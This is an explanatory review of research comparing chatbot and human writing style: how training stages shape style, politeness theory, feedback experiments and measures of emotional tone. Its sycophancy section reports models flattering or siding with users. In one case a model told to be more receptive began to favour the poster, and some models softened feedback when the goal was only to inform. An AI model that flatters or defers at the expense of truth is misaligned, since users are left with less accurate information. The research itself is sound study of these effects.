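# How Chatbot Writing Differs from Human Writing, and How Far Tuning Explains It

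## How a chatbot is trained and what counts as its style

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Their prose has a recognisable style, which linguists and computer scientists have been comparing with human writing for several years. Much of that work concerns politeness, emotional marking (words and constructions that express feeling) and impersonality (avoiding mention of the writer and the reader).

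The two invented answers below contain all three. Someone writes that their first sourdough loaf came out flat and asks what went wrong. A friend who bakes might answer: "Ugh, that's so annoying. My first three came out like that too. I bet your starter wasn't ready. Leave it until it's doubled, then mix the dough." A chatbot might answer: "What a wonderful project to take on! A flat loaf is often an indication of insufficient starter activity. Allowing the starter to double in volume before mixing may lead to a noticeable improvement."

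The chatbot and the friend give the same advice. The chatbot opens with a compliment, which linguists class as positive politeness (building rapport), and softens its advice with "often" and "may", which is negative politeness (avoiding imposition). The friend is also kind, but shows it by grumbling in sympathy, while the only feeling in the chatbot's answer is mild and pleasant. The friend uses "I" and "my" and mentions baking three bad loaves, while no person appears in the chatbot's version. The friend has a starter that "wasn't ready", and the chatbot has "insufficient starter activity". "Activity" and "improvement" are nominalizations, nouns formed from adjectives or verbs.

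### From predicting text to answering questions

A chatbot is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes repeating this over trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Web pages make up about 85% of Dolma, a public training collection of three trillion tokens.

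The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A model can already pick up style at this stage, because patterns that are common in the training text become common in the output. But the training text contains many ways of writing, and nothing at this stage trains the model to settle on one.

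The next stage, instruction tuning, repeats the same prediction exercise on example requests paired with good answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, learned from roughly 13,000 answers by human annotators, according to Barolo, while newer systems often use millions of examples, some written by people and some by other models. The model learns style directly at this stage because it imitates the wording of the answers as well as their substance. If another chatbot wrote the examples, the model also learns that chatbot's habits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, lists a "desired response style" among the things this stage teaches.

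In preference tuning, raters, who can be people or other AI systems, compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one, so nobody has to write a model answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a constraint keeps the language model from changing too much. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs of better and worse answers. Lambert describes instruction tuning as mostly a matter of format and preference tuning as "largely about *style* of language". If raters pick answers containing a particular phrase slightly more often, that phrase can spread at this stage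 without any developer asking for it.

Many developers add a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). Tone does not affect whether a mathematical answer passes the check. However, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) extended this stage to general chat in *Olmo 3*.

After training, the developer can still add a system prompt, a set of written instructions placed before every conversation. The prompt changes the model's input but not the model itself. The developer can use it to request a warmer tone or a shorter answer, and can rewrite it in an afternoon.

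In practice the stages overlap. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 model, so outsiders can see the overlap. The developers added instruction data to the last part of base training to prepare the model for tuning. Later they deliberately shaped its style by adjusting the preference data to encourage concise answers. Most companies publish much less about how they train their models.

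*Represented but misread* (2026) reports an influential view that a model acquires its knowledge in the prediction stage, and that tuning mainly teaches it the format and style of its responses. If that is right, tuning is the first place to look for the cause of chatbots' style. The view does not explain which part of tuning produces which trait.

### Style and register

Style is how a writer expresses a given content. *Stylistics Comparison of Human and AI Writing* traces this distinction to classical rhetoric, which divided discourse into matter and form. The two sourdough answers give the same diagnosis and remedy, so the difference between them is one of style.

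Style and content are seldom fully separate in real texts. The friend's three failed loaves are both information and a way of talking, and a chatbot has no such experience to report. Researchers reduce this problem by counting features that occur whatever the topic, such as pronouns, hedges and nominalizations, often from a standard list by the linguist Douglas Biber. Counting also avoids relying on readers' impressions, which can be wrong. People tend to take first-person pronouns and personal anecdotes as signs of a human author, which *Represented but misread* classes as a plausible but invalid rule of thumb.

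Register is the way of writing that people use in a given situation. A passenger might text a friend, "No trains till noon, tree on the line." The railway's notice might read, "Owing to the obstruction of the line by a fallen tree, there will be no service before 12:00." Both messages convey the same fact, and the same person could very likely have written either. Alex Reinhart, a statistician, said in a Carnegie Mellon University news item that "we adapt how we write and how we speak to the situation."

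This complicates any claim that chatbots write oddly. Each sentence of the railway notice is normal English but would be strange in a text to a friend. A high noun count therefore means little unless we know which human register it is being compared with. A chatbot can differ from people by using constructions they rarely use in any register, or by using ordinary constructions in registers where they don't belong.

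### Three comparisons and what they can show

The most common study design compares human texts with chatbot texts. It can show that they differ and by how much, but not why, because the training data, both kinds of tuning, the system prompt and the wording of the request all affect the chatbot's text. The size of the difference also depends on which human texts are used. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's story continuations with three sorts of human fiction and found that the gap was widest for stories from *The New Yorker* and smaller for stories from a free self-publishing site.

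Comparing a base model with the tuned model made from it helps narrow down the cause of a chatbot's style, because the two share their original training and any difference between them points to what happened afterwards. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares the two versions of Llama 3, both of which Meta releases, but could not do the same for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its base model. Even for Llama 3, the comparison can't show which part of tuning is responsible. It might be the raters' preferences or the kinds of task in the training examples, and the companies document neither.

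Open models allow finer comparisons between stages of training. Li and colleagues compared four versions of one OLMo model, the base model and the versions after instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. This shows the stage at which a change appears but, as they acknowledge, not which data or reward signal caused it. The prompts also differed. The base model received only the opening of a story, while the tuned versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue, so some of the difference between base and instruction-tuned text could come from the prompt.

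Comparisons of base and tuned models may also now understate the effect of tuning, because recent base models were probably trained on a good deal of chatbot prose. If a base model already writes somewhat like a chatbot, tuning will change its style less. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an OpenAI base model from 2023, as the last one trained without text produced by earlier language models. The comparison also works only within one model family. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer tuned ones, which is a sensible way to study how two generations differ, but any difference it finds could be due to tuning or to anything else developers changed in the meantime.

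The remaining design examines the data used in preference tuning, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer preferred by raters and the other rejected. If the preferred answers contain more compliments, for example, tuning on those pairs pushes a model towards compliments, but only the model's output can show whether it actually uses more of them. More compliments in the preferred answers also do not prove that raters like compliments. Raters usually have to judge which answer is more helpful or accurate, and the better-informed answer may happen to be the more flattering one. To separate the effects of style and content, an experimenter has to write the same content in two styles and let raters choose.

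The evidence that tuning causes a trait is strongest when raters prefer the trait with content held equal, tuned models show more of it than their own base models, and chatbots show more of it than people writing in the same register.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a researcher collects student essays about school uniforms and asks a chatbot for essays about climate policy. The chatbot's essays will have longer words and more abstract nouns, but the difference in topic may be the only reason. A parallel corpus removes this problem by pairing each human text with a model's text from the same starting point.

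Reinhart and colleagues took two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave the first piece to six models, asked each for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with the second human piece. The human and model continuations therefore share a topic, register and opening. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, used a similar method with 500 English and 676 Czech samples. The English samples came from a 2021 collection, early enough that people almost certainly wrote all of it.

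Milička and colleagues found that without a system prompt asking for a continuation, tuned models tended to summarise the passage, analyse it or answer questions about it. Both teams also told the models to match the passage's style, which makes the comparison demanding, because any remaining difference appeared despite that instruction. These corpora therefore test how well a model can imitate a style, which is not quite the same as how it writes by default. They are also poorly suited to studying politeness, because the continuation of a news report isn't addressed to a particular person.

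Many measures of style depend on a text's length. A longer text repeats more of its words, so its vocabulary looks less varied, and a friendly opening line takes up a larger share of a short answer than of a long one. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human continuation's.

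They also threw out base-model texts that had broken down, since such texts can distort word counts. In Reinhart and colleagues' study, the small Llama 3 base model appeared to use the name Deborah 52 times as often as people do, largely because a single document repeated it 308 times. The tuned Llama models overused "continuation" because some outputs began by announcing one. However, cleaning leaves only the base texts that stayed coherent, and it can shrink the sample. When Reinhart and colleagues dropped every source text for which any model had refused or given an unusable reply, 8,290 of the 12,000 were left.

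The wording of the request can also change the result. When Milička and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's system prompt, they tried putting the instruction to continue the passage both before and after it. Putting the instruction first led to many refusals and about half as much text. Researchers who use only one prompt can't tell whether a pattern is a habit of the model or an effect of how they phrased the prompt.

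Most early studies had a single prompt. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 of them:

| Feature of the study | Studies, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Used GPT-3.5 | 25 |
| Used models from more than one family | 15 |
| Used more than one prompt | 9 |
| Examined English | 40 |

None of the nine studies with several prompts set out to compare the language that the different prompts produced.

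Toney, Bode and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing the Humanness of Machine-Generated and Human-Authored Text*, an ACM Computing Surveys review of 17 papers up to 2024. Most of the papers had not varied the prompt, and too few had compared several models. The review adds that what seems human depends on the reader and may vary over time and between language communities, a problem that better prompting will not solve. A vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, lists the needs as prompt variation, a wider range of annotators, more models, studies that follow perceptions over time, and work in more languages. The newest models in the 17 papers were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both several generations old by late 2026. A trait found only in GPT-3.5 with one English prompt can't be attributed to chatbots in general until someone finds it elsewhere.

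## Politeness: what chatbots do differently from people

Most research on politeness, in people or in chatbots, starts from a theory that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in 1987. Its central idea is face, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of. Negative face is the wish to be left alone, or to have what Brown and Levinson call "freedom of action and freedom from imposition" (quoted in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, 2024). Criticism threatens the listener's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face because it presses them to do something.

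Speakers have four ways of handling such threats. In these examples, someone wants a neighbour to turn the music down at midnight:

| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt statement ("bald on-record") | Makes the request with no softening | "Turn the music down." |
| Positive politeness | Builds rapport | "Great playlist, Sam! Let's save the rest for tomorrow." |
| Negative politeness | Avoids imposing | "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly turn it down a little?" |
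| Indirect hint ("off-record") | Leaves the request unspoken | "I have to be up at five." |

"Negative" here doesn't mean rude. The apologetic version is what many people would call the most polite of the four.

According to the theory, as *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises it, the choice depends on who has more power, how well the two people know each other and how much the speaker is asking for. Someone might use the blunt version with a brother and the apologetic one with a landlord. The choice also depends on custom. Research that de Bigontina (2025) reviews in *RESPONSible Service*, a master's thesis on customer service, suggests that Americans lean towards positive politeness and the British towards negative. A chatbot can therefore be consistently polite but use the wrong kind of politeness for the occasion.

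### Formality, warmth and sycophancy

Polite language doesn't have to be formal. "Hey, any chance you could grab my parcel?" is casual but avoids imposing, while "Payment is overdue. Remit the full amount by Friday" is formal but blunt.

Warmth is harder to separate from politeness, although the two differ. "You look awful. Sit down, I'll cook" is affectionate but contains an insult and an order. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for making answers warmer specify caring language in a relaxed, informal style, as if to a trusted friend. That style overlaps with positive politeness but has little in common with the hedging of negative politeness. De Bigontina notes that a phrase like "Thank you for reaching out!" can count as either friendly or polite, so a researcher who counts compliments and thanks is partly counting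 friendliness.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth, and a reader can't identify it from wording alone. A blunt compliment such as "Best thing you've written. Send it off today" is honest praise if the speaker believes it, but sycophantic if the speaker found the story dull. A speaker can also be courteous without giving way on the facts, as in "Thank you for showing me the report. I'm sorry, but I can't sign it, because the sales figures are wrong."

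Researchers disagree about where politeness becomes sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, which makes hedging one of its signs. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model echoes a user's false claim despite giving the right answer to a neutral question. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) exempt a polite lead-in such as "I understand why you might think that" if the model then corrects the user. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, began with nine possible components, including hedging. After testing the items on people who had read chatbot conversations, they kept three: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

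An experiment in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to exclude hedging from the definition of sycophancy. It used comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and every comment said they were. A model rewrote the comments to be more receptive, which means acknowledging the other person's view, hedging and stressing points of agreement. Although 97.9% of the rewrites kept the verdict, they scored much higher than the originals on common measures of social sycophancy. Those measures evidently picked up courtesy as well as deference.

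Isley and colleagues then tested deference by giving models each quarrel twice, once as the poster told it and once in a neutral third-person version. They checked whether the model blamed the poster less when the poster was asking. A score of 0.5 means the change of viewpoint made no difference overall. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all from 2026, scored between 0.47 and 0.50, although their replies were much more receptive than the average top human comment. A model can evidently be courteous without siding with the user, at least in this kind of dispute.

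The two are not fully independent, however. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it had begun to favour the poster. They largely avoided this by having the model settle its verdict before softening the wording.

### Choosing among eight answers

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) compared people and models in two tasks about giving feedback. The first reused a 2020 experiment by the psychologist Erica Yoon and colleagues. In each scenario, someone has just given a performance, such as a presentation, and asks a knowledgeable person how it went. The scenario states that person's real opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts, and their goal, which is to be informative, to make the performer feel good, or both. The task is to choose that person's answer from eight options, which combine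 "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

People who want to be both honest and kind about a performance worth no hearts often choose "It wasn't terrible", which hints at the truth without insulting the performer. Zhao and Hawkins asked eleven models for 30 answers to each scenario and compared how often models and people chose each option.

GPT-4o and the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 came fairly close to the human pattern. They scored 0.75 and 0.73 on Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they match perfectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.41, and the smallest Llama models scored below 0.2 and often failed to do the task. The best models also picked "It wasn't terrible" where people did, but they tended to give the same answer nearly every time, while people spread their choices over several options.

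Zhao and Hawkins also report that models went on softening when the only goal was to inform. People with that goal often said "It was bad", while models sometimes chose something gentler. The strength of this tendency depends on the statistic. Pearson's correlation, which takes account of how often each option was chosen as well as its rank, supports the claim for several open models. The tuned Llama 3.3 scored 0.92 when the goal was to be both honest and kind, and 0.70 when it was only to inform. Spearman's correlation reverses the order, with 0.64 for the mixed goal and 0.77 for informing. GPT-4o shows no clear weakness at informing on either measure, so over-softening in this task is better described as a tendency of some models than of all.

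Models that reason before answering seem to lean towards candour. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the task with a scale of one to five stars. They treated each choice as a weighted combination of three aims: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to be a certain kind of speaker. They then estimated each model's weights from its choices. Across the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families, versions that reasoned before answering presented themselves as more concerned with information and less with kindness than versions that did not. Instructions to be informative or kind also affected the models more than they affected people. These models have since been superseded, but the result suggests that a model's balance between candour and kindness can shift a good deal with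 its settings.

### Writing the feedback freely

In their second task, Zhao and Hawkins replaced the eight fixed answers with free text, which left room for a compliment, an apology or a "perhaps". They used 208 scenarios, including some with no stated goal. For each scenario, they collected three replies from a pool of 156 people in the US or UK, and one each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. This gave 624 human replies and 624 model replies. They told the models to keep their replies as short as possible.

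Another 156 people then compared pairs of replies. When one reply was human and the other came from a model, they chose the model's in 66% of trials. The models' lead was largest when the goal was to inform and smallest when the scenario gave no goal. The models also tailored their replies, since evaluators could tell which of two model replies suited the stated goal or the number of hearts at least as well as they could with human replies.

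Zhao and Hawkins had two models label every politeness marker in the replies using Brown and Levinson's categories, then checked and corrected the labels by hand. People and models both relied mainly on positive and negative politeness, and used few hints or blunt statements. Both used more positive politeness as the number of hearts rose. But people used fewer hedges and other distancing phrases as the performance got better, while models kept using them.

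In one scenario, a poem by someone called Jenny deserves two hearts out of three, and the goal is to inform. One person replied, "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good." A model replied that it liked most of the poem but "there's definitely room for improvement". Both replies fairly convey two hearts, but the person ended on praise and the model on a reservation. This is only one pair, and the model's "definitely" is hardly a hedge. The evidence for the pattern is the counts across all the replies.

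The overall difference in strategy between people and models was statistically clear but small. Zhao and Hawkins measured it by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence between people and models was 0.023, against about 0.006 when they shuffled the labels at random. The speaker's opinion of the performance mattered far more than whether the speaker was human, since the divergence between replies to performances worth no hearts and three hearts was 0.286, more than ten times that between people and models.

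The labels are also uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels differed from the corrected ones by 0.026, slightly more than the gap between people and models. This disagreement doesn't necessarily favour either side, but it makes the exact size of the gap harder to trust than its direction.

Zhao and Hawkins suggest that listeners may take hedged praise as fainter than the speaker meant, though they did not test this. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring*, tested hedged advice on 158 people, who imagined planning something unwise, such as ordering a large pizza against dietary advice. A chatbot then either told them outright not to do it or asked whether they had considered something lighter. The polite version caused less anger and was more persuasive, but participants found it dull. Hedging has a purpose there because the chatbot is interfering with someone's plans, which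 praise for a good performance does not do.

### Why the preferred replies looked like the rejected ones

The evaluators preferred the models' replies, but apparently not because those replies contained more negative politeness, such as hedges. When Zhao and Hawkins compared preferred with rejected replies, the mix of politeness strategies hardly differed. The divergence was 0.008, which chance could explain (p = 0.087). A classifier was 83% accurate at separating human from model replies but only 54% accurate at separating preferred from rejected ones, barely better than guessing.

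Arithmetic explains part of this puzzle. If models win 66% of the comparisons, about two thirds of the preferred replies come from models and one third from people, and the rejected replies are the reverse. The gap between preferred and rejected replies is therefore only about a third of the gap between models and people. Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks roughly with the square of a small gap, so it would fall from 0.023 to about 0.002, well below what random shuffling produces. We should therefore expect the preferred and rejected replies to be nearly identical on this measure if the evaluators liked the models' replies for some reason other than their politeness strategies.

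The study does not identify why people preferred the models' replies. Zhao and Hawkins guess that some evaluators ignored the hearts and the goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. That can't fully explain the preference, since evaluators also favoured replies that matched the hearts and the goal. The models may also have written more fluently or said more in a short space. So although the 66% is good evidence that people liked these replies, it is poor evidence that they liked the hedging.

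### Base and tuned models on the same task

The multiple-choice task included four pairs of base and tuned models. In the table below, a higher correlation or a lower error means a better match with human choices. Error measures how far a model's frequencies were from the human ones.

| Model, base → tuned | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.17 | −0.02 → −0.05 | 0.052 → 0.061 |
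| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.034 → 0.023 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.36 → 0.29 | 0.043 → 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.028 → 0.033 |

Only the larger Llama improved on all three measures after tuning. Tuning made Mixtral's ranking of the answers slightly more like people's but moved its frequencies further from theirs. Size made more difference than tuning, as the large Llama base model matched people far better than the small tuned one. Before tuning, the models had apparently already learned much of the skill of choosing a tactful answer from a list, presumably from the many tactful people in the training text.

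This does not show that tuning has no effect on politeness. A correlation with human choices does not measure how polite a model is, since a model can differ from people by being either too blunt or too gentle. The models also couldn't add hedges in this task. The extra hedging appeared in the free-writing task, which included no base models. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to be harmless may have taught them to avoid imposing on people. That is plausible, but their experiment can't test it.

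Murthy and colleagues tracked how models made the same kind of choice during preference tuning. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on two sets of preference data, using two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Models put more weight on making the listener feel good when trained on the dataset built from human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness than when trained on the other, which AI raters had judged partly on truthfulness. Still, the starting model mattered more than the data or the method. The developers had already instruction-tuned and preference-tuned both starting models, so this experiment shows the effect of further tuning and can't replace a comparison with a base model.

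### Other situations, newer models and other languages

The three models in the free-writing task date from 2024 and are several generations old by late 2026. Other studies show where the finding might also hold, but none repeats that task.

The gap looks much wider in personal advice. Cheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 questions on matters such as relationships and loneliness, each with a human answer, and put the questions to eight models. They found indirect language, such as hedges and suggestions in place of instructions, in 87% of the models' answers and 20% of the human ones. The scoring method and the choice of human answers probably enlarge this gap. The study recorded only whether each answer contained indirect language, so long answers were more likely to count because they have more room for a softened phrase. Some of the people were also very direct, including one who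 told a questioner with an untrustworthy boyfriend to "End it." A doctor or a teacher might hedge more. These eight models have since been superseded, but the 2026 models that Isley and colleagues tested were still more receptive than human commenters, on a measure that includes hedging. Those commenters were also on a Reddit forum, where bluntness is customary.

Refusals go the other way. Turning someone down threatens their face, and people usually cushion it with an apology or an excuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the refusals 16 models gave when sent 200 harmful requests. Ninety per cent of the refusals were explicit, none of the models hedged, and most gave a moral reason, which puts the blame on the person asking. The researchers followed two companies' models over time, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and found that apologies fell from more than 90%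 of refusals in models from early 2024 to 0–4% in those from early 2026. The remaining softening was mostly practical, such as an offer to help with something safer.

Li, Wang and colleagues collected no human refusals, so their study can't show that models refuse more rudely than people do. Most people would presumably be blunt with a stranger who wanted help with a violent crime. The study does show that heavy hedging is not a fixed property of chatbots, and that a familiar mark of politeness can disappear within two years.

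There is little evidence from other languages. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) covers three languages, but it examines how the user's politeness affects the answer, not how polite the model is. Politeness is also hard to measure. Korean marks it in verb endings, and in *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, models acting as judges often confused the polite ending with the deferential one. Adding a simple rule that checked the endings raised agreement with human judges from 0.69 to 0.94.

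The most informative study outside English concerns taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", the passenger is expected to insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 such scenarios, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both now superseded. When custom called for taarof, the models responded correctly in 34–42% of cases, compared with 81.8% for native speakers. When it called for directness, the models responded correctly in 76–93% of cases.

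The models were seldom rude. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. A typical mistake was to accept an offer with warm thanks. Non-Iranian volunteers scored 42.3%, about the same as the best model. The English scores understated how well the models could follow taarof. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave the scenarios in Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and the other four models also improved.

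## Emotional marking: more positive words, a narrower range of feeling

Politeness and emotional marking overlap. Warm thanks, for example, are polite and also express a feeling. But much emotional marking, such as enthusiasm in a film review or despair in a diary, has nothing to do with politeness.

Studies of emotion in chatbot prose often merge four things. Balance is the amount of positive wording compared with negative. Intensity is the strength of the wording, so "I'm livid" is more intense than "I'm a bit annoyed". Variety is the number of different feelings in a text, so a letter that moves from pride to envy to relief has more variety than one that expresses only pleasure. The fourth is whether writers report their own feelings or respond to the reader's. "Heartbroken" describes the writer's grief in "I was heartbroken when the dog died" and the reader's in "You must have been heartbroken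 when the dog died".

A chatbot can match people on one measure of emotion and differ on another, so calling it "more emotional than people" means little unless we know what the study measured.

### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest way to measure emotion in a text is to count words from a list. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program popular with psychologists, has dictionaries for categories such as positive emotion and politeness, and calculates the percentage of a text's words in each. Word counts miss context and irony, as Princeton University's *Can Your Therapist’s Words Help You Heal?* points out. "Great, another flat tyre" counts as positive. LIWC also has broad and narrow categories that can produce different results for the same text. Its emotional tone score includes words associated with feelings, such as "birth" and "death", while its emotion categories count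 only words for the feelings themselves.

The NRC Emotion Lexicon, from the National Research Council of Canada, links about 14,000 English words to eight emotions, including fear, trust and disgust. It can therefore give a rough measure of the range of emotions in a text, as well as the balance between positive and negative feeling. But a word counts toward the same emotions whatever the context. If the list links "hospital" to fear, then "The hospital café does a good lasagne" counts as partly fearful.

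VADER combines a word list designed for social media with rules for negation and emphasis, so that "not good" lowers a text's score. It adds up the word scores and scales the total to a range from −1 to 1. A long comment with many mildly positive words can therefore score higher than a short one in the same tone.

Emotion classifiers are language models trained to identify the emotions expressed in whole sentences. GoEmotions, for example, was trained on 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled using 28 categories, including "neutral". It estimates the probability of each category for every sentence, and a sentence can fall into several. Classifiers can use context, but they work best on text similar to their training examples, and academic prose is not very similar to Reddit comments.

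In *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026) report that this classifier rated a cautious human sentence about frost in scrubland as 97% neutral and did not register the hedges "at least" and "usually". It rated a GPT-4o sentence about "a necessary shift that can significantly strengthen our collective resolve" as 99% approval. The 99% is the classifier's confidence that the sentence expresses approval, not a measure of how strong the approval is. A sentence calling a method "quite sensible" and one calling it "magnificent" could both score 99%. "Approval" here is closer to a favourable judgement than to an emotion.

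None of these tools, as researchers normally use them, records whose feeling a sentence expresses.

### How positive human writing already is

Human writing leans positive too. In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, which holds that people use positive words more often and more readily than negative ones.

Peter Dodds and colleagues tested the idea on a large scale in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2015). They asked native speakers of ten languages to rate about 100,000 common words for happiness from 1 to 9. The words came from 24 collections of text, including books, news, tweets and song lyrics. In all 24, the typical word scored above the neutral midpoint. The raters saw each word alone, so the result applies to vocabulary, not to the mood of whole texts.

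Even academic authors express more approval than disapproval, by about eight to one in the human-written papers that Mansfield and colleagues examined (8.3% against 1.1%). A model that copied human writing perfectly would therefore sound fairly positive, so only positivity beyond that of matched human text needs further explanation.

### Approval in academic prose

Mansfield and colleagues measured that excess with an enlarged version of Reinhart and colleagues' parallel corpus, which has continuations by twelve models instead of six. Across all registers, GPT-4o expressed approval and admiration about twice as often as people did. The gap was much wider in academic writing:

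| Writer | Neutral | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 88.6% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 20.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.2% | 21.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84.1% | 16.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o expressed approval nearly four times as often as the human authors, admiration more than five times as often and optimism eight times as often. It expressed disapproval about a third as often. The talk gives no significance tests, but we can convert its percentages to Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. Both models expressed more approval than the human authors, with an h of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for GPT-5 Mini.

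The percentages probably understate the difference for GPT-4o, because the classifier does not measure how broad or strong the approval is. It labeled as approval a human author's limited claim that inventors' moves abroad "may, in turn, have a positive impact on large distance collaborations". It gave the same label to GPT-4o's broader and stronger praise of combined approaches as "empowering us to address the pressing environmental and engineering challenges of our time".

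GPT-5 Mini is much flatter. Its share of neutral language is close to that of people. It expresses admiration slightly less often than people do, approval twice as often, and disapproval about half as often. Mansfield and colleagues take the change as a sign that emotional patterns shift with model updates. That is likely, but GPT-5 Mini is the small version of GPT-5, so size may account for some of the difference. Both models are several generations old by late 2026. All four models express approval more often and disapproval less often than people do, but the size of these differences varies a great deal.

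### Simulated conversations

Conversations give more occasion for feeling than academic papers, which give little. *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (Sandler, Choung and colleagues, 2024), an early study, used 19,533 human dialogues. In each, a crowd worker picked one of 32 emotions, described a situation that went with it and discussed that situation with another worker. The researchers then had two copies of ChatGPT-3.5 hold a conversation from each of the same starting points.

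ChatGPT's writing was slightly more positive than people's on LIWC's broad emotional tone score, at 65.7 against 54.4, a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations. The narrower emotion categories showed no significant difference. Positive emotion words made up 2.40% of ChatGPT's words and 2.36% of people's, and negative ones 1.45% and 1.49%. But ChatGPT used more than twice as many helping and caring words (1.75% against 0.72%) and about half as many words for conflict. Its higher tone score therefore probably came from helping and caring words rather than from naming more happy feelings.

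The study's evidence on variety is weaker. Sandler and colleagues report that ChatGPT's dialogues generally varied less than people's, though not in every LIWC category, and attribute this partly to a setting that makes output more predictable. Greater length would also reduce variation. The average ChatGPT dialogue had 300 words and the average human one 58, so a single word changed a human dialogue's percentages about five times as much. They also trained a classifier to tell whether a dialogue's assigned emotion was positive or negative. It scored 95.3% on ChatGPT's dialogues and 90.0% on the human ones, which suggests that ChatGPT expressed feelings in a more stereotyped way, though its longer dialogues also gave the classifier more clues.

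Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, gave eight models social roles, had them chat in groups and compared the results with chats between crowd workers. The models' chats were more positive as measured by VADER, but LIWC showed that they contained fewer emotional words and less negation and disagreement than the human chats.

The two models trained to reason before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the rest. On one of the two human datasets, o3 did not differ significantly from people. The lower positivity of these two models fits Murthy and colleagues' finding that reasoning versions of models tend to be more candid.

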